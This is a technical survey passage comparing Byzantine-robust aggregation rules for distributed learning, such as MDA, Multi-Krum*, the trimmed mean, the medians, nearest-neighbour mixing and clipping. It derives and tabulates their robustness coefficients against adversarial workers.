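Because of the f², this does not match the lower bound f/(n − 2f) up to a constant, contrary to a remark in their paper. In the abstract, they make the claim for their other rule, where it is correct. A better proof could not remove the f². If, in the example above, two honest inputs stay at +1 and the other f − 2 move to a point just above 0, the rule still selects the same Byzantine input, and the ratio of squared error to variance approaches (2f + 1)²/(2(n − f − 2)).

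### Krum scores: Multi-Krum* and the 1-mean rule

Both MDA and the 1-centre rule depend on the largest distance in a set, which one outlier can determine. Krum sums squared distances instead. Let an input's score be its average squared distance to the n − f inputs nearest to it, counting the input itself. The original Krum sums over one fewer neighbour. Farhadkhani and colleagues include that neighbour in their variant, Krum*, which raises the tolerance from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2.

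Krum* returns the input with the lowest score, while Multi-Krum* averages the q inputs with the lowest scores. Yi and colleagues' 1-mean rule takes the single best input and averages the n − f inputs nearest to it. Both averaging rules need the pairwise distances and some sorting, so they take about n²d operations, as does the 1-centre rule.

**Resilience.** Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof for Multi-Krum* rests on a limit to how far a selected input can be from the honest ones.

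1. Suppose a Byzantine input is among the q ≤ n − f selected. Then at least one honest input was left out, and its score is at least as high. All of S lies within D of that honest input, so both scores are at most D².
2. At least n − 2f of the Byzantine input's n − f nearest inputs are honest. If all of these were farther away than √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · D, the score would exceed D². So at least one honest input is within that distance.
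3. Every other honest input is at most D farther away.

A selected input is therefore within ρD of every honest input, where ρ = 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)). The published coefficient is

λ = ρ · min(1, (n − q)/(n − f))

For q = 1, which is Krum*, the coefficient is ρ, which is never below 2, so the guarantee is weaker than that of copying one honest worker. Averaging with q = n − f lowers the coefficient to ρf/(n − f), by the same replacement argument as for MDA. With n = 100 and f = 10, it is 0.229, compared with 0.222 for MDA.

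Multi-Krum* with q = n − f had already matched the lower bound on λ up to a constant in 2022, provided that the Byzantine share is bounded away from one half, although Yi and colleagues call MDA the only earlier rule to do so. Multi-Krum* also takes far less computation than MDA. Its ρ becomes large as the Byzantine share approaches one half. With f = 49, the coefficient is 5.8 for Multi-Krum*, 2.9 for the 1-centre rule and 1.9 for MDA.

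For the 1-mean rule, Yi and colleagues convert κ to λ and get √(3f(n − f))/(n − 2f). The limit above is tighter for small f. All honest inputs are within ρD of the best-scoring input, so its n − f nearest inputs are too. A kept input and a dropped honest input are therefore at most 2ρD apart, which gives λ ≤ 2ρf/(n − f). For n = 100 and f = 1, this is 0.04, compared with the published 0.18.

**Robustness.** Yi and colleagues prove for the 1-mean rule that

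κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)²

which is the same expression as the 2023 bound for the trimmed mean. Let C be the set that the rule averages. The difference between the two means satisfies

(n − f − r)(x̄_C − x̄_S) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄_C) − Σ (xⱼ − x̄_S)

where r is the number of replacements, the first sum runs over the inputs in C but not S, and the second over those in S but not C. There are at most 2f terms, so the squared length of the right-hand side is at most 2f times the sum of their squares. The honest terms contribute at most (n − f)V. The others contribute at most 2(n − f)V, because some honest input has a score of at most 2V and the winning score is no higher. The total is 6f(n − f)V, and dividing by (n − 2f)² gives the result.

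For Multi-Krum* with q = n − f, the direct bound on κ that Bareilles and colleagues added to the 2022 λ is

κ* ≤ ((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²

They also analyse smaller q. The upper bound is constant until q reaches about 17% of n (for small f/n) and then falls, so q = n − f has the best guarantee. For q = n − f, the −1, 0, +1 configuration gives κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f) when n > 3f.

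As f/n approaches zero, the upper bound approaches 1 and the lower bound approaches 0. A small change to the proof closes most of this gap, using the fact that deviations from the honest mean sum to zero over S. Bareilles and colleagues bound the deviations of the kept honest inputs as if they could all point the same way, but the sum of these deviations has the same length as the sum over the dropped honest inputs. At most f honest inputs are dropped, so this length is at most √(f(n − f)V).

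The kept Byzantine inputs need no new argument. Bareilles and colleagues show that an input with score s is at most √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · (√s + √V) from the honest mean, and that the selected scores average at most 2V. Combining the two parts gives

κ* ≤ (1/(n − f)) · (√f + (f + √(2f(n − f)))/√(n − 2f))²

For n = 100 and f = 1, the new bound is 0.064, compared with the published bound of 1.3 and the lower bound of 0.041. When f/n is small, the new bound is about 5.8f/n, so Multi-Krum* with q = n − f is order-optimal for κ as well as for λ. The same holds for the 1-mean rule. Both results require the Byzantine share to be bounded away from one half.

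The coefficients below are for 10% Byzantine inputs and combine published results with the calculations above. If a coefficient is a range, the exact κ* lies within it.

| Rule | λ, either n | κ*, n = 100 | κ*, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.22 | 2.4 to 3.8 | 22 to 27 |
| 1-centre | at most 0.33 | 2.5 to 12 | 22 to 113 |
| Multi-Krum*, q = n − f | at most 0.23 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
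| 1-mean | at most 0.46 | at most 0.84 | at most 0.84 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The exhaustive search for the smallest diameter therefore gives very little benefit at this share of Byzantine workers. Multi-Krum* has almost the same λ, a far better κ when there are many workers, and a running time that does not grow exponentially with f.

### Sneak and siege attacks

All these rules treat the tightest large cluster as the honest one. Yi and colleagues describe a case where this makes things worse. A server receives eleven vectors and allows for f = 5, though only four are Byzantine. In what they call a siege attack, the Byzantine vectors lie around the honest ones, and averaging only the tight inner cluster excludes them. In a sneak attack, the Byzantine vectors lie inside the honest cloud, close together and off-centre. The inner cluster then contains all of them,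 and the rule discards honest vectors from the edge.

The eleven points can be the same in both cases, with only the labels changed, so the server can't tell the cases apart. Yi and colleagues conclude that any rule that beats the plain average in one case loses to it in the other. The plain average is still a poor choice, because a siege attack can move it any distance, while the spread of the honest inputs limits the error that a sneak attack can cause.

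Their remedy is to have the workers vote between two models. At each step, the server computes two aggregates: the average of the tightest cluster of n − f inputs, and the average of the n − f inputs outside the tightest cluster of f. It sends both resulting models to the workers. Each worker tests them on fresh data and votes for the one with the lower loss, and the majority wins. The server offers only two candidates because a third could split the honest workers' votes.

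In image-classification runs with 35 workers, 14 of them Byzantine, and similar data on every worker, the two voting methods kept an accuracy of at least 0.61 under all six attacks tested. The best of six other rules without voting fell to 0.20 under its worst attack. Much of this advantage comes from the vote. When Yi and colleagues removed it, in runs with 20% Byzantine workers, the clustering rules did about as well under four of the attacks and much worse under the other two. Voting requires every worker to download and test two models per step. It also relies on honest workers voting for the same model, which is less certain when their data differ.

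## The five rules side by side

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a λ for each of the five rules in 2022. A year later, Allouah and colleagues proved a κ for the trimmed mean and both medians. In the table, MDA's published κ is converted from its λ, and MeaMed's is derived from the pivot lemma and the median's published κ. Δ is the smaller of 2√(n − f) and √d. The κ* column gives the values calculated above for even n.

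| Rule | λ (2022) | κ from published results | κ*, exact or limits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 2f/(n − f) | 8f²/(n − f) | about 2f²/(n − f) for large f | n²d, plus an exponential search |
| Trimmed mean | fΔ/(n − f) | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | f/(n − 2f) | nd |
| MeaMed | 2fΔ/(n − f) | 4f/(n − f) · (1 + κ of the median) | 4f/(n − 2f) to 8f/(n − 2f + 2) | nd |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − f)/√((n − 2f)n) | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) to the published κ | nd per step, approximate |
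| Coordinate-wise median | nΔ/(2(n − f)) | 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² | (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) | nd |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − f) | f/(n − 2f) | f/(n − 2f) | |

The three coordinate-wise rules take about as much computation as the plain average, while MDA is practical only for small f. With n = 100 and f = 45, even the faster search described above can visit 35 trillion branches per test. At a billion branches per second, one test takes about ten hours, and every training step needs several tests.

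### Published values for 100 workers

The next table shows the published results evaluated at n = 100 and a large d. Each cell lists the values for f = 5, 20 and 45. The last column gives λ = √(κ/2), the value implied by κ.

| Rule | λ (2022) | κ | λ implied by κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.11, 0.50, 1.64 | 2.1, 40, 295 | no improvement |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03, 4.47, 12.1 | 0.35, 2.7, 149 | 0.42, 1.15, 8.6 |
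| MeaMed | 2.05, 8.94, 24.3 | 1.1, 8.1, 399 | 0.76, 2.01, 14.1 |
| Geometric median | 2.00, 2.03, 2.74 | 4.5, 7.1, 121 | 1.49, 1.89, 7.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.3, 11.2, 13.5 | 4.5, 7.1, 121 | 1.49, 1.89, 7.8 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.05, 0.25, 0.82 | 0.06, 0.33, 4.5 | |

For f = 20, MDA is the only rule with a published guarantee better than that of copying one honest worker (λ = 1). The order of the other rules depends on the column. The geometric median has a smaller bound than the trimmed mean in the 2022 values (2.03 against 4.47), but a larger one in the values implied by κ (1.89 against 1.15). These are all upper bounds, so neither order shows which rule has the smaller worst-case error.

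### Ranking by exact coefficients

The values of κ* settle most of the comparison by variance. For coordinate-wise rules in high dimension they nearly settle the comparison by diameter too, as a short calculation shows. Take the single numbers that give a rule its worst ratio of squared error to variance, and use them in every coordinate, but assign the honest numbers to the honest workers in a new random order each time. With many coordinates, all pairs of honest vectors are then almost equally far apart. The variance is close to its largest possible value for that diameter, about D²/2, so the error is close to √(κ*/2) · D. In the limit of large d,

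λ = √(κ*/2 · (1 − 1/(n − f)))

The conversion from κ to λ therefore loses almost nothing for these rules. For n = 100 and a large d:

| Rule | λ, f = 5 | λ, f = 20 | λ, f = 45 | κ*, f = 5 | κ*, f = 20 | κ*, f = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.64 to 1.02 | 10.5 to 15.6 | 75 to 130 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.41 | 1.49 | 0.056 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| MeaMed | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.81 to 1.13 | 2.97 to 3.84 | 0.22 to 0.43 | 1.33 to 2.58 | 18 to 30 |
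| Geometric median | 0.52 to 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.03 | 1.00 to 1.74 | 1.07 to 4.5 | 1.58 to 7.1 | 8.2 to 121 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.73 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 1.58 | 8.2 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.053 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.056 | 0.33 | 4.5 |

Ranked by variance, the trimmed mean is best for every f, and no other rule can do better. MeaMed's coefficient is at most eight times the trimmed mean's. MDA ranks third for f = 5, ahead of both medians, but last for f = 20, where its κ* is at least 10.5, compared with at most 7.1 for the geometric median.

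Measured by diameter, MDA is best for f = 5, but the trimmed mean has a smaller λ than MDA for f = 20 and f = 45. Comparing 2f/(n − f) with √(f/(2(n − 2f))) shows that, in any number of dimensions, the trimmed mean has the smaller λ when the Byzantine share is between about 13% and 46%, and MDA does outside this range.

Order-optimality is a stricter criterion because a single constant has to work for every n and f. MDA is order-optimal only by diameter, where its λ is always twice the lower bound. The trimmed mean and MeaMed are order-optimal by variance but, in high dimension, not by diameter. Neither median is order-optimal by either measure. None of the five rules is order-optimal by both, although Multi-Krum* with q = n − f comes close, as shown above.

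These failures are proved gaps, because explicit inputs produce the errors:

- **MDA:** one or two honest outliers make its κ* grow as f²/(n − f).
- **Trimmed mean and MeaMed:** the cyclic example forces λ to be at least about √(f/(2n)) when the Byzantine share is small.
- **Medians:** an almost even split of the honest inputs keeps κ at 1/3 or more, however small the share.

Other differences between the published coefficients disappear on closer analysis. The 2022 λ for f = 20 is more than five times as large for the coordinate-wise median as for the geometric median. The actual values are 0.88 for the coordinate-wise median and between 0.61 and 1.03 for the geometric median, so either rule could be better. The geometric median's coefficient is the least precisely known of the five. For f = 45, the upper limit on its κ* is about fifteen times the lower limit.

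### How the coefficients change with n and f

When f is fixed and n grows, both lower bounds shrink as f/n. MDA's λ shrinks at the same rate, but in high dimension the trimmed mean's λ shrinks only as √(f/(2n)). With 5 Byzantine workers among 10,000, MDA's λ is 0.001 and the trimmed mean's is 0.016. MDA's κ* also goes to zero, but in this example it is between 0.006 and 0.009, at least twelve times the trimmed mean's 0.0005. The medians stop improving, with the coordinate-wise median's κ* approaching 1 and its λ approaching about 0.71, while the geometric median's λ never falls much below 1/2. According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, the medians differ because they do no averaging, whereas MDA, the trimmed mean and MeaMed average the values left after filtering, so noise cancels.

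When the share f/n is fixed, every λ stays bounded as n grows, and so does every κ* except MDA's. With 20% Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean's κ* is 1/3 for any n, while MDA's is at most 15.6 for n = 100 but at least 1,000 for n = 10,000. The coordinate-wise median is within a constant factor of the best possible κ, but that factor is about n/f, which is 5 for a share of 20% and 100 for a share of 1%. The 2022 values are misleading here, because the trimmed mean's published λ rises from 4.47 to 44.7 between n = 100 and n = 10,000, while its actual λ stays at 0.41.

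**f close to n/2.** The lower bound on κ grows without limit, so every rule's κ does too. MDA's λ approaches 2, but for the other four rules λ grows roughly as √n. For n = 101 and f = 50, the values are:

| Rule | λ in high dimension |
|---|---|
| MDA | 1.96 |
| Trimmed mean and coordinate-wise median (identical here) | 4.95 |
| MeaMed | 9.9 |
| Geometric median | 3.5 to 5.1 |

The coordinate-wise median's λ value comes from a simple attack. Suppose each of the 51 honest vectors has a single 1, in a different coordinate, and zeros elsewhere. If the 50 Byzantine workers send very large values everywhere, the median in each coordinate is the largest honest value, which is 1. The output is a vector of 51 ones, far from every honest vector.

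The geometric median needs a different example, in which the honest vectors are all equally far apart and the Byzantine vectors are together, far away in a perpendicular direction. The honest vectors pull the output mostly sideways. Because these sideways pulls cancel, little force opposes the Byzantine vectors, and the output moves a long way toward them before the pulls balance.

### Setting f too low or too high

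The trimmed mean, MDA and MeaMed all need a value for f, which a server rarely knows, while the medians do not. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) assumes prior knowledge of the Byzantine share and requires the estimate to be no smaller than the true share. Xie and colleagues proposed MeaMed only for cases where the number of Byzantine workers is known or easy to estimate. In ByzFL, MeaMed defaults to f = 0, which makes it a plain average unless the user changes it.

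*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when a server assumes f̂ Byzantine workers but there are really f. If f̂ is too low, the error can be unbounded. Suppose n = 100, f̂ = 5 and six Byzantine workers each send 1,000,000, while all honest workers send 0. The trimmed mean drops the five largest and five smallest values and averages the remaining 90, so its output is about 11,000. MeaMed and MDA each average 95 inputs, but only 94 are honest, so both return about 10,500. Underestimating f by one therefore removes the guarantee for all three rules.

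If f̂ is too high, the guarantee still holds, but it is weaker than it could be. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that any rule that tolerates f̂ Byzantine workers has

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂)

when only f are present. The argument reuses the zeros and ones from the original lower bound, now with f̂ ones. The rule has to return 0 even if some or all of the ones come from honest workers.

They show that combining Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing achieves this bound up to a factor of 84. They chose this combination partly because the published κ of the trimmed mean does not match the bound. However, repeating that calculation with f̂ values dropped at each end and n − f honest inputs gives an exact κ of f̂/(n − f − f̂), so the trimmed mean attains the bound with no extra factor.

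The same formula covers the coordinate-wise median, which is simply the trimmed mean with the largest possible f̂. For n = 100, that is f̂ = 49, which leaves only the two middle values to average. Substituting f̂ = n/2 − 1 gives the κ* of (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2) in the first table. For n = 100, the trimmed mean's exact coefficients are:

| Assumed f̂ | No Byzantine workers | f = 5 | f = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
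| 0 (plain average) | 0 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.056 | unbounded |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| 49 (median) | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.58 |

*On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) studies the case in the column without Byzantine workers. It proves that a rule's worst-case error without any attack grows with the number of Byzantine workers the rule can tolerate.

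In the image-classification runs of Chen, Zhang and Huang, with 16 workers, 4 of them Byzantine, and moderately different data across workers, the trimmed mean reached 24% accuracy for f̂ = 3, 74% for f̂ = 4 and 72% for f̂ = 7. Overestimating reduced accuracy much more when the workers' data differed strongly. In that case, even without an attack, accuracy fell from 66% for f̂ = 0 to 43% for f̂ = 7. When the number of Byzantine workers is unknown, the safer choice for f̂ is therefore the largest plausible number, unless the workers' data are so different that the loss of accuracy outweighs the protection.

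### Estimating f from the inputs

Some recent rules try to read f off the vectors themselves. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, propose ArKrum, which works as follows:

1. For each worker's vector, sort its squared distances to the others.
2. Take the median distance and discard every distance that exceeds it by more than the gap between the median and the smallest distance.
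3. Split the remaining distances into a near group and a far group, at the point that minimises the total squared deviation within the groups. The split gives an estimate of f for that worker.
4. Compute a Krum score for each vector using its own estimate, and select the vector with the lowest score.
5. Average the n − f̂ vectors nearest to the selected one, where f̂ is that vector's estimate.

The last two steps resemble the 1-mean rule with an estimated f. The filter in step 2 corrects a fault in the same researchers' earlier rule, rKrum, which tended to underestimate f when Byzantine vectors were extreme. A few huge distances could make up the whole far group, leaving less extreme Byzantine vectors in the near group.

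Yang and Imam tested ArKrum on classifying handwritten digits and the sentiment of tweets, with 100 workers, 48 of them Byzantine. The attacks were large random noise, smaller random noise and training on wrong labels. In most cases, ArKrum was about as accurate as Krum and a version of Multi-Krum, both of which require f as an input. It was also more stable than Krum and rKrum, which each return a single vector.

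Yang and Imam test ArKrum experimentally but prove no λ or κ for it. If fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, the median lies within the range of the honest values, but it can itself be a Byzantine value. Their justification for the filter, that the median must then come from an honest worker, is therefore not quite right. None of the three attacks was designed to distort the estimate, for instance by spacing the Byzantine vectors so that no clear gap separates them from the honest ones. The tests also used a single, very high Byzantine share, so they provide little evidence about whether the estimate is accurate when only a few workers are Byzantine.

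Estimating f cannot avoid the worst-case trade-off between tolerance and accuracy. The lower bound of Chen, Zhang and Huang applies to any function of the n vectors, including one that estimates f. If a rule tolerates 48 Byzantine workers out of 100, its κ is at least 48/52, or about 0.92, even when all workers are honest. The trimmed mean with f̂ = 48 achieves exactly this value without estimating f. A good estimate can still reduce the error on ordinary inputs, where Byzantine vectors are clearly separated from the honest ones.

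## Nearest-neighbour mixing before aggregation

The medians do badly when the honest inputs split almost evenly, because one Byzantine input then determines the result. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes this weakness. In this pre-aggregation step, the server replaces each input xᵢ with yᵢ, the average of the n − f inputs nearest to xᵢ, counting xᵢ itself. It then applies any aggregation rule to the n new vectors.

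An earlier method for machines without a central server used the same kind of average, but each honest machine could centre it on its own vector. A server has no vector known to be honest, so it mixes all n inputs, including the Byzantine ones.

The honest inputs are again 2, 3, 5 and 6, with mean 4, and a fifth input is Byzantine. Each new value is the average of four inputs.

| Input | After mixing, Byzantine input 54 | After mixing, Byzantine input 7.9 |
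|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.48 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.48 |
| Byzantine | 17 | 5.48 |

When the Byzantine input is 54, the three nearest neighbours of each honest input are the other honest inputs, so mixing replaces all four with the honest mean, 4. The median is then 4, compared with 5 without mixing. When the Byzantine input is 7.9, it is among the three nearest neighbours of both 5 and 6, and 2 is not. The median after mixing is then 5.48, which is farther from the honest mean than the 5 obtained without mixing.

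Mixing works much better on the example that shows the limits of both medians, with 500 honest workers at −1, 500 at +1 and one Byzantine worker at +1. It replaces each input at −1 with the average of 500 values of −1 and 500 of +1, which is 0. It replaces each input at +1 with the average of 501 values of +1 and 499 of −1, which is 0.002. The median falls from 1 to 0.002, close to the honest mean of 0.

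Mixing takes time proportional to n²d, both for the pairwise distances and for the n averages. Allouah and colleagues point out that Krum and MDA need the pairwise distances anyway, and that approximate nearest-neighbour searches could reduce the computation. For a median or a trimmed mean, which takes time proportional to nd, mixing multiplies the running time by roughly n. Mixing also requires a value for f, which the medians alone do not. If the server's value is too low, every group of neighbours includes a Byzantine input, which can move even the honest inputs' averages arbitrarily far.

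### The proof

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule F has coefficient κ, then mixing followed by F has a coefficient of at most

κ' = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

Let V be the variance of S before mixing. Let W be the variance of the mixed vectors yᵢ with i in S, and let b be the distance between their mean ȳ_S and the original honest mean x̄_S.

**Each mixed honest vector is close to the honest mean.** The pivot lemma from the analysis of MeaMed holds for any pivot, so it holds for an honest input xᵢ:

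‖yᵢ − x̄_S‖² ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (1/(n − f)) · Σ_S ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖²

An honest outlier is far from the other honest inputs, so its own bound is weak. Averaging over all i in S evens this out. The average squared distance over all ordered pairs in S is 2V, by the identity used to convert κ to λ, so

(1/(n − f)) · Σ_S ‖yᵢ − x̄_S‖² ≤ 8f/(n − f) · V

**Variance and squared shift fall together.** The left-hand side measures distances from the old mean x̄_S, not from the new mean ȳ_S. It therefore equals W + b², and

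W + b² ≤ 8f/(n − f) · V

**The rule adds its own error.** F receives the mixed vectors, so its output is within √(κW) of ȳ_S, which is itself b away from x̄_S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(√κ · √W + b)² ≤ (κ + 1)(W + b²) ≤ (κ + 1) · 8f/(n − f) · V

A bound on W alone would not be enough, because mixing can also move the honest mean. A step that replaced every input with the zero vector would reduce the variance to zero, but any robust rule would then return zero, however far away the original honest mean was. In the example with 7.9, mixing reduces the honest variance from 2.5 to 0.54 but moves the honest mean from 4 to 4.74, so even a rule that found the new mean exactly would have an error of 0.74. The 1 in κ + 1 accounts for this shift.

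### What mixing does for each rule

If κ is bounded by a constant, κ' is at most a constant times f/n, which makes the combined rule order-optimal by variance. The two medians and Krum meet this condition as long as the Byzantine share is bounded away from one half, but none of the three is order-optimal without mixing.

For the coordinate-wise median the result is even simpler. Inserting its exact coefficient for even n, (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2), gives

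κ' ≤ 16f/(n − 2f + 2)

This is less than 16 times the lower bound f/(n − 2f) for every f below n/2, so here the Byzantine share can be arbitrarily close to one half.

After mixing, the medians match the trimmed mean only in order of magnitude. The table compares the published values of κ for n = 100 before and after mixing.

| f | Either median | Trimmed mean | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.08 → 0.41 | 0.062 → 0.086 | 0.081 → 0.087 |
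| 5 | 4.46 → 2.30 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 2.11 → 1.31 |
| 10 | 5.06 → 5.39 | 0.84 → 1.64 | 8.89 → 8.79 |
| 20 | 7.11 → 16.2 | 2.67 → 7.33 | 40 → 82 |

The bound improves only if 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1) is less than κ, which requires

n > 9f and κ > 8f/(n − 9f)

With the published κ, the medians meet this condition when fewer than about 9.4% of the inputs are Byzantine. With the exact κ* for even n, the coordinate-wise median meets it when n > 16f + 2, which means fewer than about one input in 16 is Byzantine.

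The trimmed mean never meets the condition, with either the published or the exact value of κ. Its exact coefficient already equals the lower bound that applies to all rules, so no pre-aggregation step can improve it.

Mixing improves the bound for MDA if there are at least two Byzantine inputs and n > f(9f − 1)/(f − 1), a threshold of 55 for f = 5 and about 99 for f = 10. But when the Byzantine share is fixed, MDA's κ grows with n, which makes MDA an exception to Allouah and colleagues' expectation that κ is bounded for any standard rule. The bound after mixing also grows with n, so the theorem does not make MDA order-optimal by variance.

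### A limit for every rule after mixing

The −1, 0, +1 configuration shows how much of this is due to a loose proof. Each honest zero is slightly closer to the f Byzantine inputs, just below +1, than to the f honest inputs at −1, so its n − f nearest inputs are the zeros and the Byzantine inputs. The Byzantine inputs have the same neighbours, so mixing moves them and the zeros to the same value, just below f/(n − f).

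Any rule with a finite κ must return a value that n − f inputs share. MeaMed returns the same value on these inputs, so its lower bound now applies whichever rule the server uses:

κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f) for mixing followed by any rule

Every mixed rule, including the mixed trimmed mean, therefore has a worst-case coefficient at least four times that of the trimmed mean alone.

A small change to the proof brings the upper bound closer to this limit. When the server averages the neighbours of an honest xᵢ, at most f honest inputs are missing from the average. Each wrongly included input can be paired with a missing honest one that is at least as far from xᵢ. The 2024 proof by Dahan and Levy for their own method uses such a pairing, as does *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* in adapting mixing to a criterion without squares. The squared distance from yᵢ to the honest mean is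 then at most 4f/(n − f)² times the sum of ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² over the missing honest inputs only. The published proof extends this sum to all of S, which counts the deviation of xᵢ from the honest mean n − f times instead of at most f times. Keeping the shorter sum and averaging over i gives

W + b² ≤ 4f/(n − f) · (1 + √(f/(n − f)))² · V

This is smaller than the published bound when fewer than about 14.6% of the inputs are Byzantine. For small f/n, the factor is close to 4f/(n − f), which is also its value in the −1, 0, +1 configuration, so there is little room for improvement. With n = 100 and f = 5, the coordinate-wise median's exact coefficient is 1.07. After mixing, it is between 0.22 and 0.66.

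### The gains that the theorem does not explain

Allouah and colleagues' main experiment on handwritten digits used n = 17 workers, of which f = 4 were Byzantine. Mixing improved the lowest accuracy across attacks for all four rules they tested. But n is less than 9f, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement. In this setting, mixing raises the geometric median's bound from 8.3 to about 23.

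For n = 17 and f = 4, mixing makes the worst case of the coordinate-wise median worse. The median's exact coefficient is 1.6 without mixing, while the coefficient of any rule after mixing is at least 16/9, or about 1.78, so a better proof would not help here either.

The attacks in an experiment need not be the worst case, however. Suppose every honest vector is closer to all the other honest vectors than to any Byzantine one. Each honest vector's n − f nearest inputs are then the honest set, so n − f of the mixed vectors equal the honest mean, and every rule with a finite κ returns that mean exactly.

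Mixing helps coordinate-wise rules in particular because it compares whole vectors. In the earlier example that combined the cyclic pattern with −1, 0 and +1, every Byzantine vector is far from all the honest ones. For n = 101 and f = 10, the trimmed mean has an error of about 1.05 without mixing and zero with it.

Allouah and colleagues also found that mixing improves the trimmed mean in practice, even though the trimmed mean is already order-optimal. They suggest that an average-case analysis could explain this. The example supports their suggestion, since a worst-case coefficient does not reflect inputs on which the error disappears.

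### Clipping instead of dropping

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, generalise mixing to any step that turns a coefficient κ into δ(1 + κ). For nearest-neighbour mixing, δ is 8f/(n − f). They obtain half of that, 4f/(n − f), from a step that limits the influence of distant inputs instead of dropping them:

yᵢ = xᵢ + (1/(n − f)) · Σ clip(xⱼ − xᵢ)

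The sum is over all n inputs, and clip shortens any difference longer than a cap τ to length τ. The bound on clipped sums comes from *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024), which studies machines that exchange vectors directly.

One suitable cap is the 2f-th largest distance from xᵢ, which Gaucher and colleagues use in a related rule. At most f of the 2f farthest inputs lie outside S, so at least f of them are in S. Clipping shortens each of these honest differences by its excess over τ, while the inputs outside S add at most fτ in total. If h is the number of honest inputs among the 2f farthest, then

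(n − f) · ‖yᵢ − x̄_S‖ ≤ (sum of the h honest distances) − hτ + fτ

Since h is at least f, the terms with τ add up to zero or less. Squaring the sum of at most 2f distances gives a factor of 2f instead of the 4f in the pivot lemma. Averaging over S as before gives δ = 4f/(n − f).

For the honest inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6, the median after clipped mixing is 4.75 whether the Byzantine input is 54 or 7.9. With ordinary mixing, the median is 4 when the Byzantine input is 54 and 5.48 when it is 7.9. Clipping therefore does better against the subtle attack of 7.9, but it never removes the Byzantine input completely.

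The bound for clipped mixing improves on κ if n > 5f and κ > 4f/(n − 5f). The first condition still fails for n = 17 and f = 4, so the geometric median's bound rises from 8.3 to 11.5.

### Averaging after the rule instead of before

Mixing needs n pivots because the server does not know which inputs are honest. A robust rule's output already has a guarantee, so Dahan and Levy's method, described earlier alongside MeaMed, uses that output as its only pivot and averages once around it. The pivot lemma gives this method a bound of 4f/(n − f) · (1 + κ), half the published bound for mixing. In Dahan and Levy's experiments, the method often did as well as mixing but lost accuracy under strong attacks that were hard to distinguish from the honest workers' noise.

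The server can also clip around the rule's output. Gaucher and colleagues propose a rule that starts from a guess v and repeats the step

v(new) = v + (1/(n − f)) · Σ clip(xᵢ − v)

with the 2f-th largest distance from v as the cap. This is close to centred clipping, but the server computes the cap from the inputs and does not need to know the honest variance. If the squared error of v is at most κV, one step reduces it to at most 2f/(n − f) · (1 + κ)V. For n > 3f, repeated steps bring the coefficient down towards 2f/(n − 3f). Gaucher and colleagues call this the tightest coefficient they know of, though the trimmed mean's exact value, f/(n − 2f), is smaller.

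The next table applies each method to the geometric median with its published κ. The last row shows a calculation for a single clipped step that starts from the geometric median.

| Method | Extra time | n = 100, f = 5 | n = 100, f = 10 | n = 17, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median alone | none | 4.46 | 5.06 | 8.3 |
| Mixing first | n²d | 2.30 | 5.39 | 23.0 |
| Clipped mixing first | n²d | 1.15 | 2.69 | 11.5 |
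| Averaging near the output | nd + n log n | 1.15 | 2.69 | 11.5 |
| One clipped step from the output | nd | 0.57 | 1.35 | 5.8 |

Mixing takes the most computation of these methods. By these bounds, it also gives the weakest guarantee, and only the clipped step improves the guarantee when 4 of 17 workers are Byzantine. Dahan and Levy found that combining mixing before the rule with averaging after it can improve accuracy further. For n = 100 and f = 5, the combination's bound is 0.69. Averaging near the output twice, without mixing, gives a bound of 0.45 and takes far less time.

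Mixing is still used. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies it before the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, in a training method whose workers compress the vectors they send.

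## Bucketing before aggregation

Bucketing is an older and cheaper pre-aggregation step than mixing. Karimireddy and colleagues designed it for the same weakness, the tendency of medians and Krum to follow a few workers and ignore the rest. The server does the following:

1. Shuffle the n inputs at random.
2. Cut the shuffled list into groups of s. The last group may be smaller.
3. Average each group, and pass the n/s averages (rounded up) to any aggregation rule.

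Bucketing takes time proportional to nd. In an earlier version, the server copied every input s times and spread the copies over n groups. Karimireddy and colleagues found that the two versions converge at almost the same rate, and preferred bucketing because it leaves the aggregation rule fewer vectors to process.

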